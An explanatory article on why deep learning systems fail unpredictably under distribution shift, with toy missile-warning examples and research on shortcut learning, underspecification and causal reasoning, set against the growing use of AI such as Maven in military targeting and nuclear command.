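# Brittleness of deep learning systems and unpredictable failures in high-stakes command

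## What deep learning systems are and how they enter military command

Deep learning is a method of building software from examples. Engineers adjust the numerical weights of a neural network, a many-layered stack of simple arithmetic units, until its outputs fit the examples. The method underlies most current image recognition and the large language models behind chatbots. Armed forces use it to find targets, summarize intelligence and propose courses of action. These systems can do very well on cases like those in their training data but fail abruptly on cases unlike them, often with no outward sign. In military command, especially over nuclear weapons, such a failure can contribute to irreversible decisions.

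An early military example is an experimental US Air Force target recogniser that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Engineers first gave the program oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile, all from one sensor. They then gave it data from a different sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from nearly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90%. Simpson found the overconfidence more worrying than the errors, and he blamed the training data.

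These are a general's round figures for one prototype, and recognisers have improved a great deal since, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate a current system would be. The pattern of failure is still useful because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and an operator could not have told this from the program's stated confidence.

### How engineers train and test a network

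Each unit in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum. Many designs set negative sums to zero before passing them on. In a network that classifies images, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces a score for each possible label. A final step converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the output is "missile, 90%", the same weights produced both the label and the percentage, and no separate part of the network checks the percentage.

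Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs an example whose right answer the engineers know, and calculates an error, a number that grows as the score for the right label shrinks. Calculus then gives the slope of the error for every weight: how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. Each weight takes a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

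The computer repeats this over thousands or billions of examples. No one writes down what a missile is. Instead, the weights come to encode whatever regularities in the pixels reduce the error. These regularities are correlations, meaning features that appear with the label more often than chance would produce. A finned outline correlates with missiles, but sand does too if only the missile photographs were taken in a desert. A system that draws its rules from statistical associations, whether or not they reflect causes, is a correlative system.

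A large network can simply memorise its training examples, so a good fit to them proves little. Engineers therefore set part of the data aside before training and measure accuracy on this held-out test set. If a network labels 950 of 1,000 held-out images correctly, its accuracy on further images of the same kind is about 95%, give or take a point and a half. That margin accounts for chance in which images landed in the test set, but not for a change in where the images come from, since the held-out and training images share a source. If a recogniser trained on oblique views scores 95% on held-out oblique views, that score does not indicate how accurate it would be on overhead views.

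In rule-based software, by contrast, a programmer writes out the conditions, such as treating an object as a missile if its speed, altitude and path fall within certain limits. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile early-warning systems use rules like these to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. They add that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning people can see, predict and verify. They also stress determinism, the property that the same input always gives the same output. However, an image recogniser with fixed weights will normally return the same answer for the same image too, so determinism alone does not distinguish the two kinds of software. The more important difference is that engineers can read written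 rules beforehand. Such rules also fail in situations their programmers did not foresee, but a reviewer can look for those situations by going through the rules. Reading a file of several million weights would not reveal that a recogniser assumes, for example, an oblique view.

### Brittleness and related terms

This weakness is usually called brittleness. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Missy Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy aviator, says it occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". In practice, performance drops sharply once conditions leave the range for which engineers trained the system. Her everyday examples are speech software that understands a New Yorker but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia, and a driverless car that loses its lane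 when snow covers part of the markings. These examples predate today's much larger models.

Brittle systems can fail because of a distribution shift or an edge case. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it meets in use. The move from oblique to overhead views was one, and the first snow of winter is another for a car trained in sunny weather. An edge case is a single rare or unfamiliar situation that training and testing covered thinly or not at all. Cummings describes one that ended in a crash. A lorry driver backed up very slowly to get more room, expecting the vehicle behind to do the same, but it was a driverless shuttle that could not reverse. This could have happened in ordinary weather with the sensors working normally, which is why it is hard to guard against edge cases by watching for changed conditions.

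Simpson's diagnosis suggests collecting more data, but Cummings doubts how far that can go, since every new sensor, and every new set of conditions it meets, requires another round of collection and training. Armed forces also have a harder time getting suitable data than car makers do. According to the Defense One article, a military may hold a great deal of overhead imagery and very little of anything else, and pictures of pedestrians from every angle are much easier to get than pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles. Engineers partly fill the gap with synthetic data, images that a computer generates from real ones, which helps with the angles and conditions they thought to include.

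### Command and control, and its nuclear form

Command and control (C2) is the arrangement of people, procedures and equipment through which commanders understand a situation, decide, and direct forces. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as events unfold. The US military definition it adopts does not specify who or what performs each function, so an analyst can say that software has taken over a step without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

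Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the corresponding arrangement for nuclear forces. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, takes its five functions from the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022:

- detecting an attack, warning of it and working out what kind of attack it is
- planning nuclear operations and adapting the plans
- connecting the president with advisers to decide
- receiving the president's orders and carrying them out
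- managing and directing the forces

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear command system has to guarantee that the weapons will always work when the president gives that order and never without it. These requirements conflict because anything that speeds up the response to an order tends to remove delays and checks that prevent use without one.

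Hays traces automation in military command to SAGE, a 1950s air defence network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors, and to the warning satellites of the 1970s, which detected missile plumes by their infrared signature. Deep learning differs from this earlier automation because programmers do not write its rules.

### A scale of roles

The harm a brittle system can do depends heavily on what it is used for. Richard and colleagues cite a long-standing division of automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. The scale below follows the same progression and also covers who makes the final decision.

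| Role | What the system does | If no person responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | Detects and labels objects or events | No action follows |
| Summarising | Condenses many reports into one picture | No action follows |
| Recommending | Proposes or ranks actions | No action follows |
| Deciding unless vetoed | Chooses an action and allows time for an objection | The action goes ahead |
| Deciding alone | Chooses an action and carries it out | The action goes ahead, and no one had a chance to stop it |

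Sensing, summarising and recommending are forms of decision support. With "deciding unless vetoed" the default flips, and the system holds command authority.

The scale records a system's formal authority, but its actual influence can be greater. Richard and colleagues make this point about AI agents, which are language models equipped with tools, memory and a control loop so that they can carry out multi-step tasks. When an agent assigned only to summarise also chooses which sources to query, it decides part of what the commander will know, a decision the staff used to make.

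### Where AI stands on the scale now

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that is the Pentagon's flagship AI software for warfare. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, shows it filling all three support roles at once. Computer-vision networks find possible targets in satellite and drone video and mark them with yellow boxes. Language models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could make a strike, and a person orders the strike from the same screen.

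According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, puts the later total at more than 13,000 targets and says Maven and a companion data platform compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Cameron Stanley was the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, testifying to Congress in May about his own programmes, and all his figures for the war measure volume, speed or use. He gives none for misidentified targets and does not mention the February strike on a school in Minab. AI's role in that strike remains disputed. Use of Maven has grown quickly, from over 50,000 users in May by Stanley's count to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart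 System*.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which builds on the Maven work. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a release from the Department of War (a name used alongside "Department of Defense" since 2025), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The release states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". It does not make clear how much is left for commanders to decide when they receive a finished list of options and have little time to ask what is missing from it. The Pentagon renamed the office in charge the "Super Intelligence Office" in November and kept its programmes running, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

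AI has entered nuclear systems more slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote in June that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, though some efforts continued, such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In November Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still described American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the sensor reports. Official policy also keeps humans in control. Hays quotes Gen. Anthony Cotton, commander of US Strategic Command, who promised the Senate in 2025 a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. In November 2024, China and the United States publicly agreed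 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) is less reassuring. It finds that AI is already entering the wider nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, all of which can affect how leaders interpret a warning. The two accounts are compatible because Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers everything that feeds into a nuclear decision. Stanley's testimony lists the president among the decision-makers whom Maven serves, so a learned system could shape a president's view of a crisis even if the warning chain contained no such system.

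There are also signs of interest in the upper part of the scale. In October, Tucker described a new body, AUTOWARCOM, with a large task ahead of it (*The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, 2026). A month earlier, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, had asked companies for AI that can reduce confusion in missile defence (Peck, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026). DIU's call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), is for software that merges radar, satellite, video and intelligence data and displays the result within five seconds of the data's arrival, with two seconds as the goal. Its alerts must support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". With an analyst in the loop, a person has to act before anything happens. A human on the loop watches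 and can intervene, and an automated workflow runs without anyone involved. Such a workflow might only turn a sensor towards a new object, and a call for proposals is far from a fielded system. But DIU wants software that can work in all three modes from the outset, so a later move up the scale might require little more than a change of settings.

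## How training on correlations produces rules that break

### What training rewards

Training pushes down a single number, the average loss over the training examples. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) give the standard form in *Predicting is not Understanding*:

average loss = (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example N) ÷ N

For a classifier, the loss on one example is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If p is 99%, the loss is 0.01. If it is 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it is 1%, the loss is 4.6. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss, so training favours rules that rarely make them on the training examples.

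The formula does not include causes, so any feature that raises p on enough training examples lowers the average. It covers only the N examples, so training does not directly limit what the network does in situations missing from them.

### A toy missile-warning classifier

Real early-warning systems use rules that programmers wrote, so the following classifier is purely an illustration. Its job is to tell missile launches from other bright events, such as fires. The training data contain 5,000 launches and 5,000 non-launches, and the classifier has two features to go on:

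- Feature A is the infrared signature of the exhaust. It points to the right answer 95% of the time, in peace and in war.
- Feature B is the location. It points to a launch if the event happens at a known test range. Nearly all the launches on record are peacetime tests, so B is right 99% of the time in the training data.

In war, the missiles come from silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and B never indicates a launch. B is therefore right about every non-launch and wrong about every launch, which makes it right 50% of the time if the two remain equally common.

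The features are independent given the answer, so A is as likely to be right when B is wrong as when B is right. Both are therefore right in 0.95 × 0.99 of the 10,000 training cases, or 9,405. Only B is right in 495, only A is right in 95, and both are wrong in 5.

The features conflict in 590 cases (495 + 95), and B is right in 495 of them, or 84%. The rule with the lowest average loss therefore follows B in every conflict, with a stated confidence of 84%. When the features agree, they are right in 9,405 of 9,410 cases, so the stated confidence is 99.9%.

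A network needs only two weights to express this rule. If A and B each equal +1 for a launch and −1 for no launch, the score with the lowest loss is

score = 2.94 × A + 4.60 × B

and the probability of a launch is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score). Each weight is the logarithm of the odds that the feature is right: ln(95 ÷ 5) = 2.94 and ln(99 ÷ 1) = 4.60. B has the larger weight simply because it was right more often.

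| Situation | Cases | Rule is right | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training or held-out data, A and B agree | 9,410 | 9,405 | 99.9% |
| Training or held-out data, A and B conflict | 590 | 495 | 84% |
| War, A and B agree | 5,000 | 4,750 | 99.9% |
| War, A and B conflict | 5,000 | 250 | 84% |

On held-out data the rule is right in 9,900 cases out of 10,000, and its average stated confidence is also 99%, so the engineers have no reason to worry. In war, conflicts rise from 6% of cases to half of them, because A still picks up most launches and B picks up none. The rule is now right in only 5,000 cases out of 10,000, because it misses all 5,000 launches. Its average stated confidence falls only to about 92%, halfway between 99.9% and 84%.

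A rule using only the exhaust signature would have been right 95% of the time in both peace and war. But its average loss on the training data is 0.20, compared with 0.06 for location alone and 0.03 for the two combined, so training moves away from it. It would also rank last on a held-out test.

### Shortcut learning

Feature B is a shortcut, a feature that predicts well on the training data without causing or defining the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many failures of this kind under one name and illustrated the idea with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those images, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. The network used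 position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Held-out images from the same source could not have exposed this, because their stars and moons were in the same corners as in training.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token that appeared in the image. Because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well with little information about the lungs.

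In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how well a network could identify military vehicles from only the ground around them in synthetic aperture radar images. This type of radar can image the ground at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, the main test for recognising vehicles in these images has been MSTAR, a public set covering ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99% on it. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a modern network on the thin frame of ground that was left. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

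A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, was meant to avoid this problem and has 40 types of civilian vehicle in several scenes. With the vehicles blanked out, the network still reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Shaya then trained it on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on a factory, a city and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. Blanking out the surroundings instead of the vehicle raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background there was making the network worse. That is still very poor, and the background probably explains only part of the drop. The size of that part is hard to estimate because the square Shaya kept was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fills about 45, so a lot of ground remained in view.

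Shaya tested a network that had first trained on about 180,000 radar images and found that it relied on the background more than one that had first trained on ordinary photographs. With the vehicles blanked out, the radar-trained network scored 79.2% on MSTAR, six points higher than the other. Both scored 99.1% on whole images, so anyone comparing the usual scores would have seen no difference.

Some shortcuts are invisible to people, unlike a background, which someone might think to check. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) shows that image models also pick up the faint traces that camera settings and file compression leave in the pixels. These traces correlate with subject matter more than one would expect. In a very large collection of web images, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. In another experiment,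 a standard set of training images was recompressed so that each class tended to have its own compression setting. The stronger this link was, the more the compression traces interfered with the network's recognition of objects. A military that photographed enemy launchers mostly with one kind of drone, and civilian lorries mostly with another, could create the same sort of link without anyone noticing.

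### Why training settles on the easier rule

In the toy classifier, location won because it was more accurate than the exhaust signature in the training data. But training can also settle on a shortcut that is less accurate than the true rule, if the shortcut is easier to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for one simple kind of network and data in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the usual downhill adjustment of weights, here with a fresh batch of examples at each step.)

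In this model, every example is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a function called "exclusive or" (XOR). The third number is the shortcut, and equals the right answer in all but a small share of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. A network that learned XOR would never be wrong, but one that copied the third number would be wrong on that small share.

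XOR is harder to learn because neither of the first two numbers is any use without the other. If the first is +1, the answer is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. The third number is useful by itself, so the slope of the loss favours it from the start. The proof follows what happens next:

1. Within a very short time, the weights on the shortcut line up with the network's output weights, so that every unit pushes the answer in the direction of the third number.
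2. The shortcut's weights then grow like compound interest, with each step adding an amount proportional to what is already there. The weights for XOR grow at a similar rate, but their head start is smaller by roughly the square root of d. With 10,000 numbers per example, that is a factor of about 100.
3. Soon the network gives confident, correct answers on nearly all the examples. The loss on those examples is close to zero, so they produce almost no slope. The XOR weights needed that slope to grow, and they stall.

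As d grows, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the others. Random guessing would give 50%, so the network is reliably wrong where the shortcut fails, even though it has seen about as many examples as it would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The theorem applies to two-layer networks and to an almost perfect shortcut, one whose share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as d grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated weaker shortcuts, some units eventually learned XOR, though others kept the shortcut. So a network may eventually learn more than the shortcut if the training data contain enough exceptions and training goes on long enough. The warning-classifier case is closer to the theorem's assumptions, since a peacetime archive might hold almost no launches from outside the test ranges.

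*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) also gives evidence of the third step, in a more realistic classifier. It tracked how strongly individual examples influenced the weights of a network that learned to flag toxic comments. Comments that fitted the shortcut soon had almost no influence. Those that contradicted it had a strong influence at first, but this decayed as well. Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the decay to such networks memorising the exceptions, which lowers the training loss without teaching them a better rule.

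### Underspecification

Retraining the toy classifier from new random starting weights would not help, because the training data would still lead it to rely on location over exhaust. But often the data fit several rules equally well. Suppose that A and B had agreed in every training case. Each training step would then change their two weights by the same amount, so the initial difference between the weights would remain. When A and B conflict in wartime, with A at +1 and B at −1, the score equals that difference. Some runs of the same training program would therefore follow the exhaust signature and be right 95% of the time in war, while others would follow the location and miss every launch, even though all of them would have the same accuracy on held-out data.

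Many models can fit the data and pass the test equally well but behave differently elsewhere, and which of them training produces is more or less arbitrary. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Even a two-number model of an epidemic can fit the same early data in different ways and predict very different outcomes. Early case counts show only how fast infections are growing, and the growth rate equals the daily transmission rate minus 1 ÷ (days a patient stays infectious). A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days, so the early data fit both equally well. With the first pair of numbers, each patient infects an average of three others at the start, and about 30% of the population is ill at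 the peak. With the second, each patient infects an average of 1.4 others at the start, and the peak is under 5%.

To see whether real networks have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones. Most of the drop was common to all the copies, and the seed moved each score a few points up or down. A larger classifier that had first trained on a much bigger image collection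 was far more accurate, but its copies also varied more on altered images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images and 0.09 on ordinary ones.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to score how similar two sentences are, using a different random seed for each. All the versions matched human scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then compared each version's scores for pairs such as "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking" with its scores for the same pairs with "woman" in place of "man". The gap between the two scores shows whether a version associates a job with men or women. The correlation between this gap and the actual share of women in each job was about 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others. Some versions relied on gender much more than others, even though their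 test scores were nearly the same.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, when guessing would give 50%. The low-scoring models had apparently learned to treat a sentence as following from another if it uses the same words.

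*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gives some reason to worry less about the seed. It reports results for 1,000 image classifiers trained with identical settings but different random seeds, after removing the effect of which images happened to be in the test. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on images like those in training and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects, which is more than seven times larger but still small. These results are compatible with McCoy's. Average accuracy over thousands of varied images can stay steady even if the copies rely on somewhat different features, whereas McCoy's swapped sentences isolate a single rule that each copy either learned or did not. Model size may also matter. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel,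 2025) found that larger language models grow more alike again late in training, while small ones never do.

Retraining creates a practical problem for a military buyer because it produces a new model. An updated target recogniser could pass the same acceptance test as the old one and still behave differently in a new theatre, even if the engineers had changed nothing they thought important.

### Remedies during training

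The information needed to identify the right rule has to come from outside the usual training and test data. Teney and colleagues list several possible sources, including data from different environments, pairs of examples that differ only in the feature that matters, and an expert's assumptions about the task. They also developed a way to train several models on the same data while forcing each to use different features. This reveals alternative rules, but someone still has to choose among them. The remedies below differ mainly in how much engineers have to know about the shortcut beforehand.

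**More varied data.** In the toy example, replacing 500 of the 10,000 training cases with wartime ones, half of them launches from outside the test ranges, raises accuracy in war from 50% to 95%. Among the cases where the exhaust points to a launch and the location does not, there are now about 283 launches and 248 non-launches, so the best rule switches to the exhaust signature in those cases. But the engineers have to know that location will stop being informative, and they have to obtain data on wartime launches, which in practice means simulating them.

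Adding variety to the training data does little unless it brings the data closer to the test conditions. Shaya tested this by varying the angle from which the radar looks down, one of the things that changed in the Air Force test that Simpson described. Every network received the same number of images, taken from one, two or three angles. Accuracy depended on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, averaging 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 and 26% at 45. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks with one training angle scored 57.9% and those with three scored 56.3%. Since the total was fixed, each extra angle took images away from the others, and a programme that added images without removing any might do better.

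Filling the gaps for only some vehicles can make the network worse at recognizing the others. Shaya gave most classes training images at the test angle but left a few without any. At a gap of 45 degrees, those few classes scored 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no class had images at the test angle. The network mostly mistook them for vehicles it had seen from that angle. Armed forces could realistically face this problem because they can photograph their own vehicles from every side but an adversary's only occasionally.

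Altering the training images at random is a cheaper way to add variety. Stojnić and colleagues found that changing colours, blurring and converting to grey made a network much less sensitive to camera and compression traces. In separate experiments on finished models, training against compression traces alone also reduced sensitivity to other traces. Engineers can therefore use such methods without a full list of shortcuts, but they need to know what the right answer does not depend on. Random colour changes are a poor choice for reading traffic signs, for example, because colour is a sensible cue there, as Teney and colleagues point out.

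**Reweighting groups.** Another approach keeps the data and changes how much each example counts. In the toy training set, location is wrong in 100 cases out of 10,000. If those 100 together count as much as the other 9,900, location is right for only half the total weight and becomes useless, so the best rule follows the exhaust signature. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) similarly minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a small dataset with balanced groups.

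Both methods need someone to name the shortcut and to label, for at least part of the data, which examples fit it. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested them and several others in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, using small image sets with very strong shortcuts, as might occur in medicine or other safety-critical work. The need for these group labels was a major obstacle, and a tool for finding the groups automatically worked poorly when examples that didn't fit the shortcut were very rare. It was also hard to choose good settings, because the data for comparing them contained so few of these examples. The most consistent method needs no group labels and creates altered copies of the training images to break the link between shortcut and answer.

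For text, software can now do part of the work of finding shortcuts. UNMASK, a system by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), uses a language model to propose suspicious patterns and write each one as a line of code that checks sentences for it. The system keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, then edits them out of sentences to see whether the classifier's answer changes. It uses the confirmed patterns as group labels for reweighting. This raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on the test set that McCoy's swapped sentences come from. On a set of online comments, it matched the result achieved with hand-labelled groups. No one has to know the shortcut in advance, but the language model has to propose it and express it in code, which is easier for a word like "never" than for a compression trace.

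**Generative classifiers.** Li and colleagues propose a more basic change. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns what images with each label look like, then chooses a label based on how likely the image would be under each one and how common each label is. Because it has to model the whole image, it cannot stop learning once it has found a shortcut, even if engineers do not know what the shortcut is.

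The researchers compared this method with ordinary training and several reweighting methods on five standard tests, and it did best on the unfamiliar or rare cases in all five. On a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, accuracy for the worst group rose from 32.2% with ordinary training to 79.4%. On tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data, it rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. The gain on satellite images was smaller, from 27.5% to 35.8%. On the online comments, accuracy for the worst group rose eight points, but overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The image versions are also very slow because they run the network many times for every possible label, and Li and colleagues call the amount of computation "impractically high" for now.

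The method also assumes that the shortcut is less consistent in the training data than the true feature. Li and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the shortcut was right 90% of the time. When the true feature was almost noiseless, a simple generative classifier ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while an ordinary one needed thousands. When they made the true feature noisier, so that it alone would be right about 95% of the time, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

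The missile example violates the assumption outright. A generative classifier would learn that 95% of launches have the exhaust signature and that 99% happen at a test range. Given a launch from somewhere else, it would calculate that a non-launch is about five times as likely as a launch (0.05 × 0.99 against 0.95 × 0.01). Its confidence would be 84%, as before, and it would miss the same 5,000 launches.

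## Whether larger models have outgrown correlation

Networks such as radar recognisers are small by current standards and learn from fixed collections of data. The largest models of 2026 train on far more varied material and can act and learn from the results, so a recogniser's shortcuts may be a poor guide to them. Critics often call deep learning "merely correlative", and a network's rules do usually come from correlations. A stronger claim is that these rules can never capture causes, however large the network. If that were true, making networks larger would not cure their brittleness.

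### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining.

A simulated drone fleet shows the difference. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with a scenario called the "antenna trap", in which storms break some of the drones' antennas. A working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to come back. In an example with invented numbers, a commander sends out 1,000 drones and 770 return, 680 of them with broken antennas. No one knows the state of the antennas on the lost drones.

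**Association.** How many returning drones have broken antennas? The records give the answer directly: 680 of 770, or 88%.

**Intervention.** How many drones would return if engineers armoured every antenna so that none broke? The records cannot settle this, because they fit at least two explanations equally well:

| | Working antenna attracts the enemy | Working antenna protects the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
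| Antennas that storms break | 800 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Return rate with a broken antenna | 85% | 76% |
| Return rate with a working antenna | 45% | 90% |
| Drones that return | 770 | 770 |
| Returning drones with broken antennas | 680 | 680 |
| Return rate if no antenna breaks | 45% | 90% |

An engineer who saw so many broken antennas might well armour them. Armouring would cut the return rate from 77% to 45% if the first explanation is right, but raise it to 90% if the second is. More records of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, but a trial with a few dozen armoured drones probably would.

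**Counterfactual.** An armoured drone with a working antenna did not return. Would it have returned if the antenna had been broken? Suppose trials have confirmed the first explanation, and that out of every 100 drones, 55 are lost with working antennas and 15 with broken ones. If a broken antenna never causes a loss, those 15 would be lost either way, and a broken antenna would have saved the other 40 of the 55. The probability that the missing drone would have returned is then 73%. But the 15 could instead all be drones that would have survived with a working antenna. A broken antenna would then have saved all 55, and the missing drone would certainly have returned. Trials cannot distinguish these possibilities because the same drone cannot fly the same mission twice. Commanders ask this type of question whenever they investigate a loss.

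The causal hierarchy theorem, which *RAudit* (2026) summarises, generalises both points. Associations alone are not enough to answer questions about interventions, and data from interventions are not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Further assumptions can sometimes make an answer possible, for example that a broken antenna never causes the loss of a drone.

### The causal-model theorem

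The hierarchy theorem is about what data can establish. It leaves open whether a system needs causal knowledge to make good decisions, since some other regularity might be enough. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that nothing else is enough if the system has to do well under a wide enough range of conditions. They measure performance by regret:

regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

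Utility is a score for how good the outcome is, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent has bounded regret if it never falls short of the best policy by more than a fixed amount, whichever shift in the set occurs. According to the theorem, the choices of such an agent contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the outcome. The model becomes exact as the bound falls to zero. The proof relies on several assumptions:

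- The set of shifts is very large. It includes every change that someone could make to a variable without regard to the others, such as fixing its value, and every random mixture of such changes. Variables that the agent cannot observe also count.
- The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Knowing makes the task easier, so the result also covers agents that have to work out the change for themselves.
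- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The decision does not alter the things that determine the outcome. Labelling an image meets this condition, but moving a brigade usually does not.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, in which a variable can change without affecting expected utility.

A researcher recovers the model by looking for the point where the agent's choice flips. For example, a drone's software might have to choose between crossing an enemy zone and flying round it, without knowing whether the antenna works. Crossing is worth +1 if the antenna is broken and −1 if it works, and flying round is worth 0. The researcher knows these values and wants to find p, the chance that a storm breaks an antenna.

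1. The researcher tells the agent that there has been a storm with probability q, and that otherwise someone has made sure the antenna works.
2. The expected utility of crossing is q × (p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q), which simplifies to 2pq − 1.
3. An optimal agent flies round while this is negative and crosses once it is positive. As the researcher raises q from 0 to 1, the choice flips at q = 1 ÷ (2p).
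4. If the flip comes at q = 0.625, then p is 0.8, so a storm breaks 80% of antennas.
5. The researcher repeats the procedure for clear weather, this time mixing it with a guaranteed broken antenna, and finds a chance of, say, 10%. Imposing a storm changes the antenna's chance of breaking, so the storm is a cause of the damage.

The full proof does this one variable at a time, holding the rest fixed. An agent with a little regret may flip too early or too late. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, the flip in this example could come anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, which puts p between 76% and 84%. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret while it is small, and the reconstructed model may omit weak causal links.

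A system whose choices do not encode such a model must therefore exceed the regret bound under at least one shift in the set. The theorem does not identify that shift or how likely it is in practice, so it cannot be used to forecast a failure. It also applies to people, and the set is so large that no human commander would keep regret low across all of it either. The important question for a military buyer is whether the system fails under shifts that are likely or that an enemy can cause.

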